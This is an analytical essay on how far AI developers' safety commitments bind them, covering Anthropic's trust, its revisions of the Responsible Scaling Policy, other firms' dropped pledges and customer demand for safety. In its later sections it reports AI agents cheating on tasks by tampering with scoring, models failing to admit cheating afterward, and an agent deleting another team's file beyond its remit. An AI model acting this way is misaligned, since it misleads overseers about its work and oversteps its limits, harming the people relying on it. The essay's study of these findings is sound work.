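Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its breakdown, and OpenAI went nearly five. OpenAI has gone another three years since, and Anthropic has gone about three and a half since it set up its trust. Together, the three companies have had two breakdowns in roughly 32 years of operation, or one every 16 years. At that rate, a company would have about an 80% chance of getting through its first three and a half years without trouble, so Anthropic's lack of trouble so far is almost no evidence that its design is better. Fried and Reiter are confident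 that the kill switch lowers the risk, but they say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis.

These averages are crude, because an ice cream company with a powerful owner has little in common with an AI developer, and the risk surely varies from year to year. The cases are better evidence of what is possible, though not of how often to expect it. OpenAI's crisis shows that a board with full legal control can lose to its own employees, and the two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's show that guardians and a profit-seeking owner can coexist for a long time.

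### Influence behind closed doors

The public record may make mission-protecting boards look worse than they are, because people mostly hear about them when something has gone wrong. In 2008 the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the independent directors, they objected that this would betray the company's social mission, and Unilever then kept the factory open. Their account appeared in a legal complaint in 2022. If the two sides had never gone to court, outsiders might not know of it.

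Anthropic's trustees could now be influencing managers in ways that outsiders can't see. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined in early 2026, the trust had no veto over major transactions but was entitled to five days' notice of some of them. The trustees also choose directors and can advise managers who are willing to listen. A manager who knows that the trustees will see a plan may remove the riskiest part before sending it. The trustees then have nothing to object to, and outsiders can't tell whether they influenced the plan or were ignored. Even a visible decision can be ambiguous. When Anthropic's board approved a weaker version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the directors the trust had chosen may have thought it wise, or may have felt they had no choice.

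The most direct evidence for separating the two possibilities would be dated drafts of the same plan from before and after the trustees saw it, or board minutes in which the trust's directors voted differently from the others. If the trustees had rejected candidates the founders preferred, that would show some independence. Researchers could also compare the decisions that require notice with similar ones that don't, to see whether the first group was handled more cautiously.

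For five months in 2026, the trust's directors were not in the majority, which offers a rough natural experiment. If managers pushed through plans in that period that they had held back before, the trust's majority had probably been restraining them. But the period was short, and Anthropic was then preparing its stock market listing, so a change in behavior could have had several causes. No change would be equally hard to interpret, since everyone expected the trustees to fill the empty seat eventually.

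Anthropic could easily settle part of the question. In their commentary for its annual public benefit report, the trustees could say how many notices they received, how often they asked for a change and how often the company made one, without revealing any product plans. Suppose they reported twelve notices, four requests and three changes. Readers would know that managers had changed some plans because the trustees asked, though not whether the changes mattered. Several years without a request would suggest that the trustees were either very satisfied with the company's plans or not examining them closely.

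## What does it cost a developer to break a public safety promise?

Trustees and directors do most of their work in private, but outsiders can compare a published promise with what the company does. Such a promise is a reputational commitment if the company keeps it to avoid losing trust, staff or sales.

### Future trust against a gain today

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) explains why a firm would keep making a good product when customers can't judge it before they pay and no court will enforce the promise of quality. In their model, customers pay a trusted firm more than the product costs to make, and they stop buying for good if it cheats them. The firm stays honest as long as the extra money it expects from future sales is worth more than what it would save by cheating.

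The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's safety promise. Let V be the yearly value of other people's trust, including that of staff and customers, and let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the value today of a dollar that the company expects next year. A company that breaks its promise now loses V in every later year, which costs it δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on. The promise holds while the gain is smaller than that sum:

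G < δV / (1 − δ)

As an invented example, suppose trust is worth 10 a year to a company, and breaking its promise would lose that trust from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.8, the future losses are 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, which add up to 40, so the company would keep its promise if breaking it gained less than 40. With a discount factor of 0.5, the losses add up to only 10. The gain needed to justify breaking the promise is then three quarters smaller, even though trust is worth the same each year.

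A company may have a low discount factor because it is impatient or because it doubts that trust will matter for long. If it discounts money by 5% a year and sees an 84% chance that its reputation will still matter next year, its discount factor is about 0.8. If it puts that chance at 53%, the factor is about 0.5. A developer that expects a short, decisive race is in the second situation, because it thinks it will have either won or become irrelevant within a few years. The race also raises G, since a few months' lead may decide the winner. But if governments end up choosing which companies may train the most capable models, a good reputation could be worth more near the end of the race than at the start.

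The promise also has to be precise enough for outsiders to recognize a breach. The economist David Kreps argued in 1990 that a firm can't plan for every situation, so its reputation has to rest on a simple principle that others can see it following. AI developers seldom offer such a clear principle. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

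Even a precise promise is weak if nobody outside the company learns of a breach, or if those who do can't withhold anything the company needs. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can punish a firm that cheats by buying elsewhere. But a promise to prevent a catastrophe mostly protects people who buy nothing from the developer, so they have to rely on staff, regulators and business partners to punish a breach.

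These weaknesses compound one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that observers would agree that the company broke its promise, a 50% chance that they would find out, and a 50% chance that they would then act. The expected loss is one eighth of what it would be if all three were certain. If the full loss is 40, the company comes out ahead on average by breaking the promise for any gain above 5.

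### The pause commitment and its escape clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-documented safety promise in the industry. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, note that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

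A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened the clause in the policy's second version, in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it said it would also urge the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor with weaker protections might have met the new test. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) nonetheless presented the second version as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

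Anthropic also made smaller revisions, which it lists in a public log (Anthropic, 2026). The log includes an admission from 2024 that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. The second version of the policy doubled the time between rounds to six months. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. On May 14, 2025, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the company revised the rule because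 it would soon have to meet it.

The early versions still did some good, because their published requirements seem to have made Anthropic build safeguards it might otherwise have put off. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections took, and Anthropic kept them when it dropped the pause commitment.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought every frontier developer should do.

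| What a model could do | What Anthropic will do by itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument, but against well-funded attackers |
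| Sabotage work that people rely on it to do | Report on the models' abilities and behavior and on its own monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate AI research | Fund ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish the results with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

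Anthropic's policy now only recommends the most expensive security standard, which would protect models from theft by governments. Anthropic also stopped describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Both depend on facts that rivals keep secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether either applies.

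Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

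Version 3.0 also raised an important threshold. The previous version required a written safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The public still got much of the information because Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the company no longer promised to write a safety case for the next model.

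### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was a collective action problem: if it paused development and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was giving up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it.

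The argument depends on how much a pause would help more reckless rivals. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A pause would avoid that risk but might let a more reckless company take the lead. The pause would make the world safer only if that company's lead added less than 2 points. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this added risk, and a company that wants to keep going has a reason to overestimate it.

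The company also had an incentive to understate what its models could do, since declaring that one had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any promise that depends on a company's own measurements has this weakness. Raising the penalty for a breach can make it worse, because it gives the company more reason to find that its models are still well below the threshold.

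Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but then warmed to it. They compare three options for Anthropic: honor the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it openly and disclose more. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

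They still have serious reservations. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report in which a developer admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment won't alarm people in the same way. Other developers might cite the change to weaken their own policies without disclosing more. Anthropic could also have promised more without giving up much, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models. And if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

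Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and some of them were less careful, so the case for a conditional promise was about as good then as in 2026. The main difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had far more to lose by stopping.

### How firm the promise had looked

Critics object both to the change and to how Anthropic had described the old policy. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, had taken the commitment to mean that if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to control them, the company "would stop building them".

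Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. The company did not hide the escape clause, which was public, but it put the reassuring sentence at the front of the document and the exception in a footnote. For more than two years, it could benefit from the trust that a firm promise earns while remaining free to use the exception.

The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of Anthropic's failings that included version 3.0. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility and that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

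Calvin also objected to a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53. He said it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. By putting its legal obligations in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, Anthropic has probably kept the state from enforcing the promises. The fines would not be much of a deterrent anyway, since the maximum is $1 million per violation and Anthropic took in that much about every 38 minutes at the sales rate it reported in February 2026.

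### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified that the company might still pause when the policy didn't require it to. This reassured some readers but added no new commitment, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.2 did more, because it let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

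According to its changelog, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tightened some disclosure requirements and loosened others. Anthropic now has to disclose in general terms when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Version 3.4 was still in force on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page.

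A company that can revise a promise without losing much trust doesn't need to break it. Suppose an open revision would lose the company only a quarter as much trust as a breach. In the earlier example, the company would then revise the promise whenever it stood to gain more than 10, instead of keeping it for any gain up to 40. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish it the day it takes effect. Requiring a six-month wait before any weakening takes effect would make the promise much stronger, because a company in a close race could no longer get out of it in time.

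The Roadmap goals, though formally weaker, have fared well so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of the target date. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic set it and judged the result, and meeting it didn't require delaying a product. Anthropic will soon face a harder test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date, and anyone will be able to see whether it does.

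### Looking for the penalty

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for dropping the pause. The company had raised money at a $380 billion valuation twelve days before version 3.0. At its listing price in November 2026, it was worth about $1.4 trillion, nearly four times as much. Its sales also kept growing.

This doesn't show that the change cost the company nothing. A 2% drop in Anthropic's value would have been a loss of about $28 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of safety work, and nobody could have spotted it in a rise of $1 trillion. Investors may even have rewarded the company for weakening its promise, because the change removed the risk that it would stop selling new models.

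Anthropic dropped the pause the same week its dispute with the Pentagon reached its peak, which makes the effect on its reputation harder to isolate. Many people admired the company for refusing to give way to the government, and the same people might have thought less of it for dropping the pause.

The evidence on hiring is also unclear. SignalFire reports that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers, so the company still attracts people, but there is no matching figure from before the change. The year's resignations aren't clear evidence either, because Mrinank Sharma left before the change and Jacob Coxon's warning was a prediction. Anthropic probably has the best data. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice, so the company could compare how many candidates mentioned the RSP before and after February.

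Anthropic lost some trust among people who follow AI safety. Williams and Freund report that some observers have less confidence in its new commitments, and Calvin still held the change against it eight months later. Other criticism is harder to trace to version 3.0. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP shortly before its listing. It adds that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. The institute might well have condemned it even if Anthropic had kept the old policy.

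The penalty may have been that Anthropic had to do more to be believed. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to admitting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which is expensive and intrusive. A company whose word people accepted would need them less. But more capable models and the summer's security incidents also gave Anthropic good reasons to let evaluators in, so the broken expectation explains at most part of the decision.

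### OpenAI's computing pledge and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, spread over four years. In May 2024 people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never received close to that much, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The pledge was less precise than it sounded. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computing power it had, or whether the team should get an equal share each year or most of it at the end. The pledged share of OpenAI's computing power also shrank as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it owed the team 20, which would be only 2% of the total once it had secured 1,000. Outsiders couldn't see a shortfall until members of the team talked about it.

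OpenAI mainly lost staff. Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", and he was one of many safety researchers who left that year. Investors were less bothered, and in October 2024 OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion, almost twice its level at the start of the year. The people who left were mostly those the pledge was meant to support, so losing them may have done little harm to a company that had already moved on to other priorities.

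Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was clear, and journalists noticed within hours when the company removed it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the next day, but analysts blamed the disappointing cloud sales and plans to spend $75 billion in a year that the company had just reported.

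The reaction inside Google was easier to connect to the decision. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the pledge. Google did not restore the pledge. By 2025 defense work could have brought in much more revenue than when the staff won the pledge.

### Does a safety brand pay more?

A company known for safety has more trust to lose by breaking a promise, but research on other industries suggests that its reputation may also protect it. In *Order in the Court* (2018), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King studied more than 500 employment discrimination lawsuits in the United States. Prestigious companies were less likely to be found liable, but those that lost received harsher punishments. The researchers interpreted this to mean that a company with a good reputation gets the benefit of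 the doubt until its offense is certain, and is then judged more harshly because of that reputation.

The reaction to version 3.0 fits the first half of that pattern. Anthropic had revised a policy that always allowed revisions, and no one could point to a model it had trained in violation of the old rules. Williams and Freund became more sympathetic as they studied the details. If Anthropic had instead trained a model that its published policy forbade, people who joined the company or bought from it because of that policy would have felt deceived, and the damage could have been far greater. This is a guess, because no AI developer with a safety mission has yet broken a promise so plainly.

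Companies with weaker reputations get less attention. The press took more than a year to report that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status. This makes promises risky for the companies that take them most seriously, since a developer that never published a pause commitment can't be criticized for dropping one. Companies will promise less or hide more if critics treat an honest revision as harshly as a secret breach. But if critics forgive every revision, companies will keep a promise only until it becomes burdensome. Penalizing every weakening, and concealed ones much more heavily, seems the best compromise, but it requires outsiders who can discover what companies conceal.

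### What outside reviewers can see

After Anthropic replaced the pause with disclosure, the easiest way for it to fail the public was to publish a misleading report. Readers can't tell from the public version alone whether a report is misleading, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has begun to check.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR and published their findings in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling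 out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

None of this breached the RSP, in which Anthropic promises to assess its risks candidly but not that the assessment will be good enough. The review does show how a breach could be discovered. If a future model is more capable, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer apply, and readers will already know that the other reasons were weak.

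The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have censored their review or blocked its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was embarrassing. But when a company can block reviews, a run of favorable ones is hard to trust, because the public would never see those it had blocked.

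METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because the RSP's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a great deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

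A figure of 1.97 is below 2, so the public statement may have been literally true. But if the measurement could be off by 20% either way, the real figure might be from about 1.6 to 2.4. With that much uncertainty, even a precise threshold can leave the company to decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic had also changed the definition a week before the date METR's review focuses on. Since version 3.4, a doubling doesn't count if AI is merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasoned that progress in that case might never accelerate, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

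The public could see very little of the evidence for this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anyone who accepts those conclusions is therefore relying on METR's reputation as well as Anthropic's, and METR will have to protect its reputation while depending on Anthropic for access.

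## Do business customers pay for safety?

Before signing a contract, a company can ask for evidence that an AI model is safe or reliable, and can buy from a rival developer if the evidence is poor. If enough companies do this, a developer can profit from making safer or more reliable models. This is a form of differentiation, which means winning customers by offering something that rivals don't.

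### When safety sells

A developer doesn't sacrifice profit by supplying a protection that buyers value, can observe and can't get elsewhere. Suppose a protection costs the developer $60 a month per customer and is worth $100 a month to each. If only one developer offers it, that developer can charge almost $100 extra and keep nearly $40.

The profit disappears if customers can't tell who provides the protection. If they know only that half of all developers do, they will pay about $50 extra for any model. A developer that provides the protection then loses $10 a month on each customer and has a reason to stop providing it. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the example.

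Competition does less damage. If every developer visibly offers the protection, they undercut one another until the extra charge falls to about $60, which only covers the cost. The protection then no longer sets any developer apart, but dropping it would still lose a developer money, because customers would want $100 off and the developer would save only $60.

In all three cases, the customer mainly considers harm to itself. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in 10,000, saving the world $10 million on average. A customer that would bear one hundred-thousandth of the damage gains only $100 of that, and it gets this benefit even if somebody else pays for the safeguard.

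### What a business gets for its money

The table sorts some common safety measures by who needs them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. Manipulated inputs are web pages, emails or files in which an attacker has hidden instructions for the model.

| Safety measure | Who suffers without it | Can a buyer check it? | Does a buyer have reason to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that don't cheat on tasks | The buyer | Partly, through tests and daily use | Yes |
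| Resistance to manipulated inputs | The buyer and its own customers | Partly, through tests | Yes |
| Protection of customer data | The buyer and its own customers | Partly, through contracts and audits | Yes |
| Legal cover, such as help with copyright claims | The buyer | Yes, in the contract | Yes |
| Limits on weapons knowledge | The public | Partly, through outside tests | Little, and less if the limits block legitimate work |
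| Monitoring for misuse | Victims of hackers and other misusers | Hardly | Little, and some buyers object |
| Security against theft of the model | The public and the developer | Hardly | Little, unless it also protects the buyer's data |
| Slower development | The public | Yes | No, because better models arrive later |

Some safety spending protects both business customers and everyone else. Keeping intruders out of a developer's servers protects the model as well as the customers' data. Customers may also be paying for part of the research on controlling advanced AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If cheating and more dangerous behavior have a common cause, a company that pays for an honest coding agent also helps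 protect everyone else.

Customers can only demand an end to cheating they notice, so a model could satisfy them either by not cheating or by hiding it better. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading models in July 2026, the models often failed to admit afterward that they had cheated, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Anthropic's dependence on business customers

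Business customers should have more influence on Anthropic than on most AI developers, because relatively few consumers use its products. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* reported in June 2026 that 80% of Anthropic's business came from companies. eMarketer forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini.

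Anthropic's amended stock market filing gives more detail. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, together supplied 74% of revenue. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with about $3.5 billion from the top five. A few large customers acting together would be expensive to refuse, though no single one can dictate terms.

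Estimates of Anthropic's market share often come from investors with a financial interest in the result. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on models, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Menlo had surveyed 495 American decision-makers, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

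A month later, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, put OpenAI first with about 56%. The figure comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of those companies, 78% were using OpenAI's models in regular operations and 44% were using Anthropic's.

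Each firm's survey results favor the company it has invested in, though the samples also differ. Andreessen Horowitz left out start-ups, including the AI coding companies that use models heavily. More recent data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The customer count doesn't show which company earned more from businesses.

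### Why buyers choose a model

The best survey evidence that safety wins customers dates from 2024, when Menlo surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies. Their most common reason for moving to a new model was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). These figures total 173%, so respondents could give more than one reason.

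With 600 respondents, each figure in the ranking has a margin of error of about four points, so the four reasons are practically level. Menlo also combined security and safety in one answer, so a bank worried about leaks and a charity worried about biological weapons would have given the same reply. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's gains that year to some companies switching from OpenAI's GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art.

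Later surveys suggest more clearly that customers choose models for their capability. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and concluded that performance determines which developer they choose, according to a summary in BigDATAwire (2025). Executives told Wang and colleagues that rapid gains in capability had led them to adopt models for software development and data analysis, the two areas where Anthropic was ahead. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while many of OpenAI's customers stayed with older ones that worked well enough. The executives cited capability, but newer models can also be safer, so their use doesn't rule out safety as a motive.

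Coding accounts for much of Anthropic's growth. Claude Code, its programming agent, became generally available in May 2025 and was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Anthropic. That was about 18% of the company's sales at the time. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's revenue growth.

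Claude is expensive, so low prices don't explain the growth. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on it in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Buyers were evidently paying extra for something, more likely good code than safety.

Safety could still matter more than these surveys suggest if buyers use it to draw up a shortlist. A hospital might reject every developer that won't sign a privacy agreement and then choose the most capable model from the rest. The hospital would probably give capability as its reason, even though a developer without the agreement had no chance of winning the contract. Wang and colleagues found some support for this, as 65% of their executives preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, easy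 integration and simple purchasing. But they mainly trusted firms like Microsoft, which have no founding safety mission.

If buyers do work from a shortlist, a developer that breaks one of their basic requirements should lose business quickly, however good its models are. This happened to Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

### Safeguards that cost sales

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, to let it keep their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days. It wanted to catch sophisticated misuse. A hacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, and a developer can connect them only if it has a record.

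Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of this data, and they had to give up that protection to use the new models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing the data would have broken privacy rules. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the policy would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

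The policy probably cost Anthropic revenue, though nobody outside the company can say how much. Mowshowitz considers the company's 45% growth in the third quarter weak by its own standards. He lists the retention terms, which Anthropic discusses in its stock market filing, as one possible cause. Other possible causes he lists include disappointment with several Claude models, an impressive new OpenAI model, and a summer lull. Even a 2% loss of revenue from the policy would have been about $340 million in one quarter.

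Less than three months after imposing its data retention rule, Anthropic announced a compromise. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system runs automated monitoring in the customer's own cloud, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. While the plan was still in preparation, Popular AI (2026) had pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that it would change who holds the data without restoring zero retention. By late November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

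In this case, customers who wanted one kind of safety, protection of their data, weakened a measure designed to protect other people from cyberattacks. The compromise may work for both groups if the new monitoring catches as much as the old. But a hacker who spreads an attack across accounts at several companies might escape detection, because no single company's records would show the whole attack. Anthropic has released few technical details, so outsiders can't judge how well the new monitoring works.

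Customer demand explains why Anthropic changed the rule, but not why it introduced a rule that so many customers disliked. Something else must have led the company to risk losing them, whether its mission, fear of liability or the hope of avoiding a scandal.

Safety filters can drive customers away because malicious requests are so rare that even an accurate filter may refuse many more legitimate ones. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly refusing 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Customers experience the wrongful refusals but don't see the attacks the filter prevented. When Anthropic changed its retention policy, it acknowledged complaints about its safeguards as well as about price and data.

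The anonymous website Mentat describes a particularly unpopular filter in Fable 5. When the model detected that someone was doing advanced AI research, it passed the request to an older, weaker model without telling the user, who still paid full price. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible within a week. Customers had good reason to object to the secrecy, whatever they thought of the limit. Other customers object to the limits themselves, as the Pentagon did.

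### Do the careful companies sell safer models?

Until recently, buyers comparing models on safety had to rely mostly on what each developer chose to publish. VentureBeat compared what three companies disclosed about attacks that use manipulated inputs. Anthropic reported how often these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in different uses, with rates from 0% to 78.6%. OpenAI published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A company that publishes a figure as bad as 78.6% is betting that buyers will value its candor. VentureBeat later compared newer models and found that developers still used different tests, which made their results hard to compare.

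Independent tests make this easier. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

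| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic's best models did well, but a buyer who cared only about this test would choose OpenAI. If a company ran 1,000 tasks like these scenarios a day, Fable 5.2 would cheat on about 41 and Astra on about eight. The results are consistent with the looser claim that a founding mission helps, since the two developers that began with one took the top seven places. But Gemini 4 Neon did better than Claude Opus 5, and Google's two models in the table are nearly 55 points apart, so a buyer learns more from a model's score than from its developer's founding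 mission.

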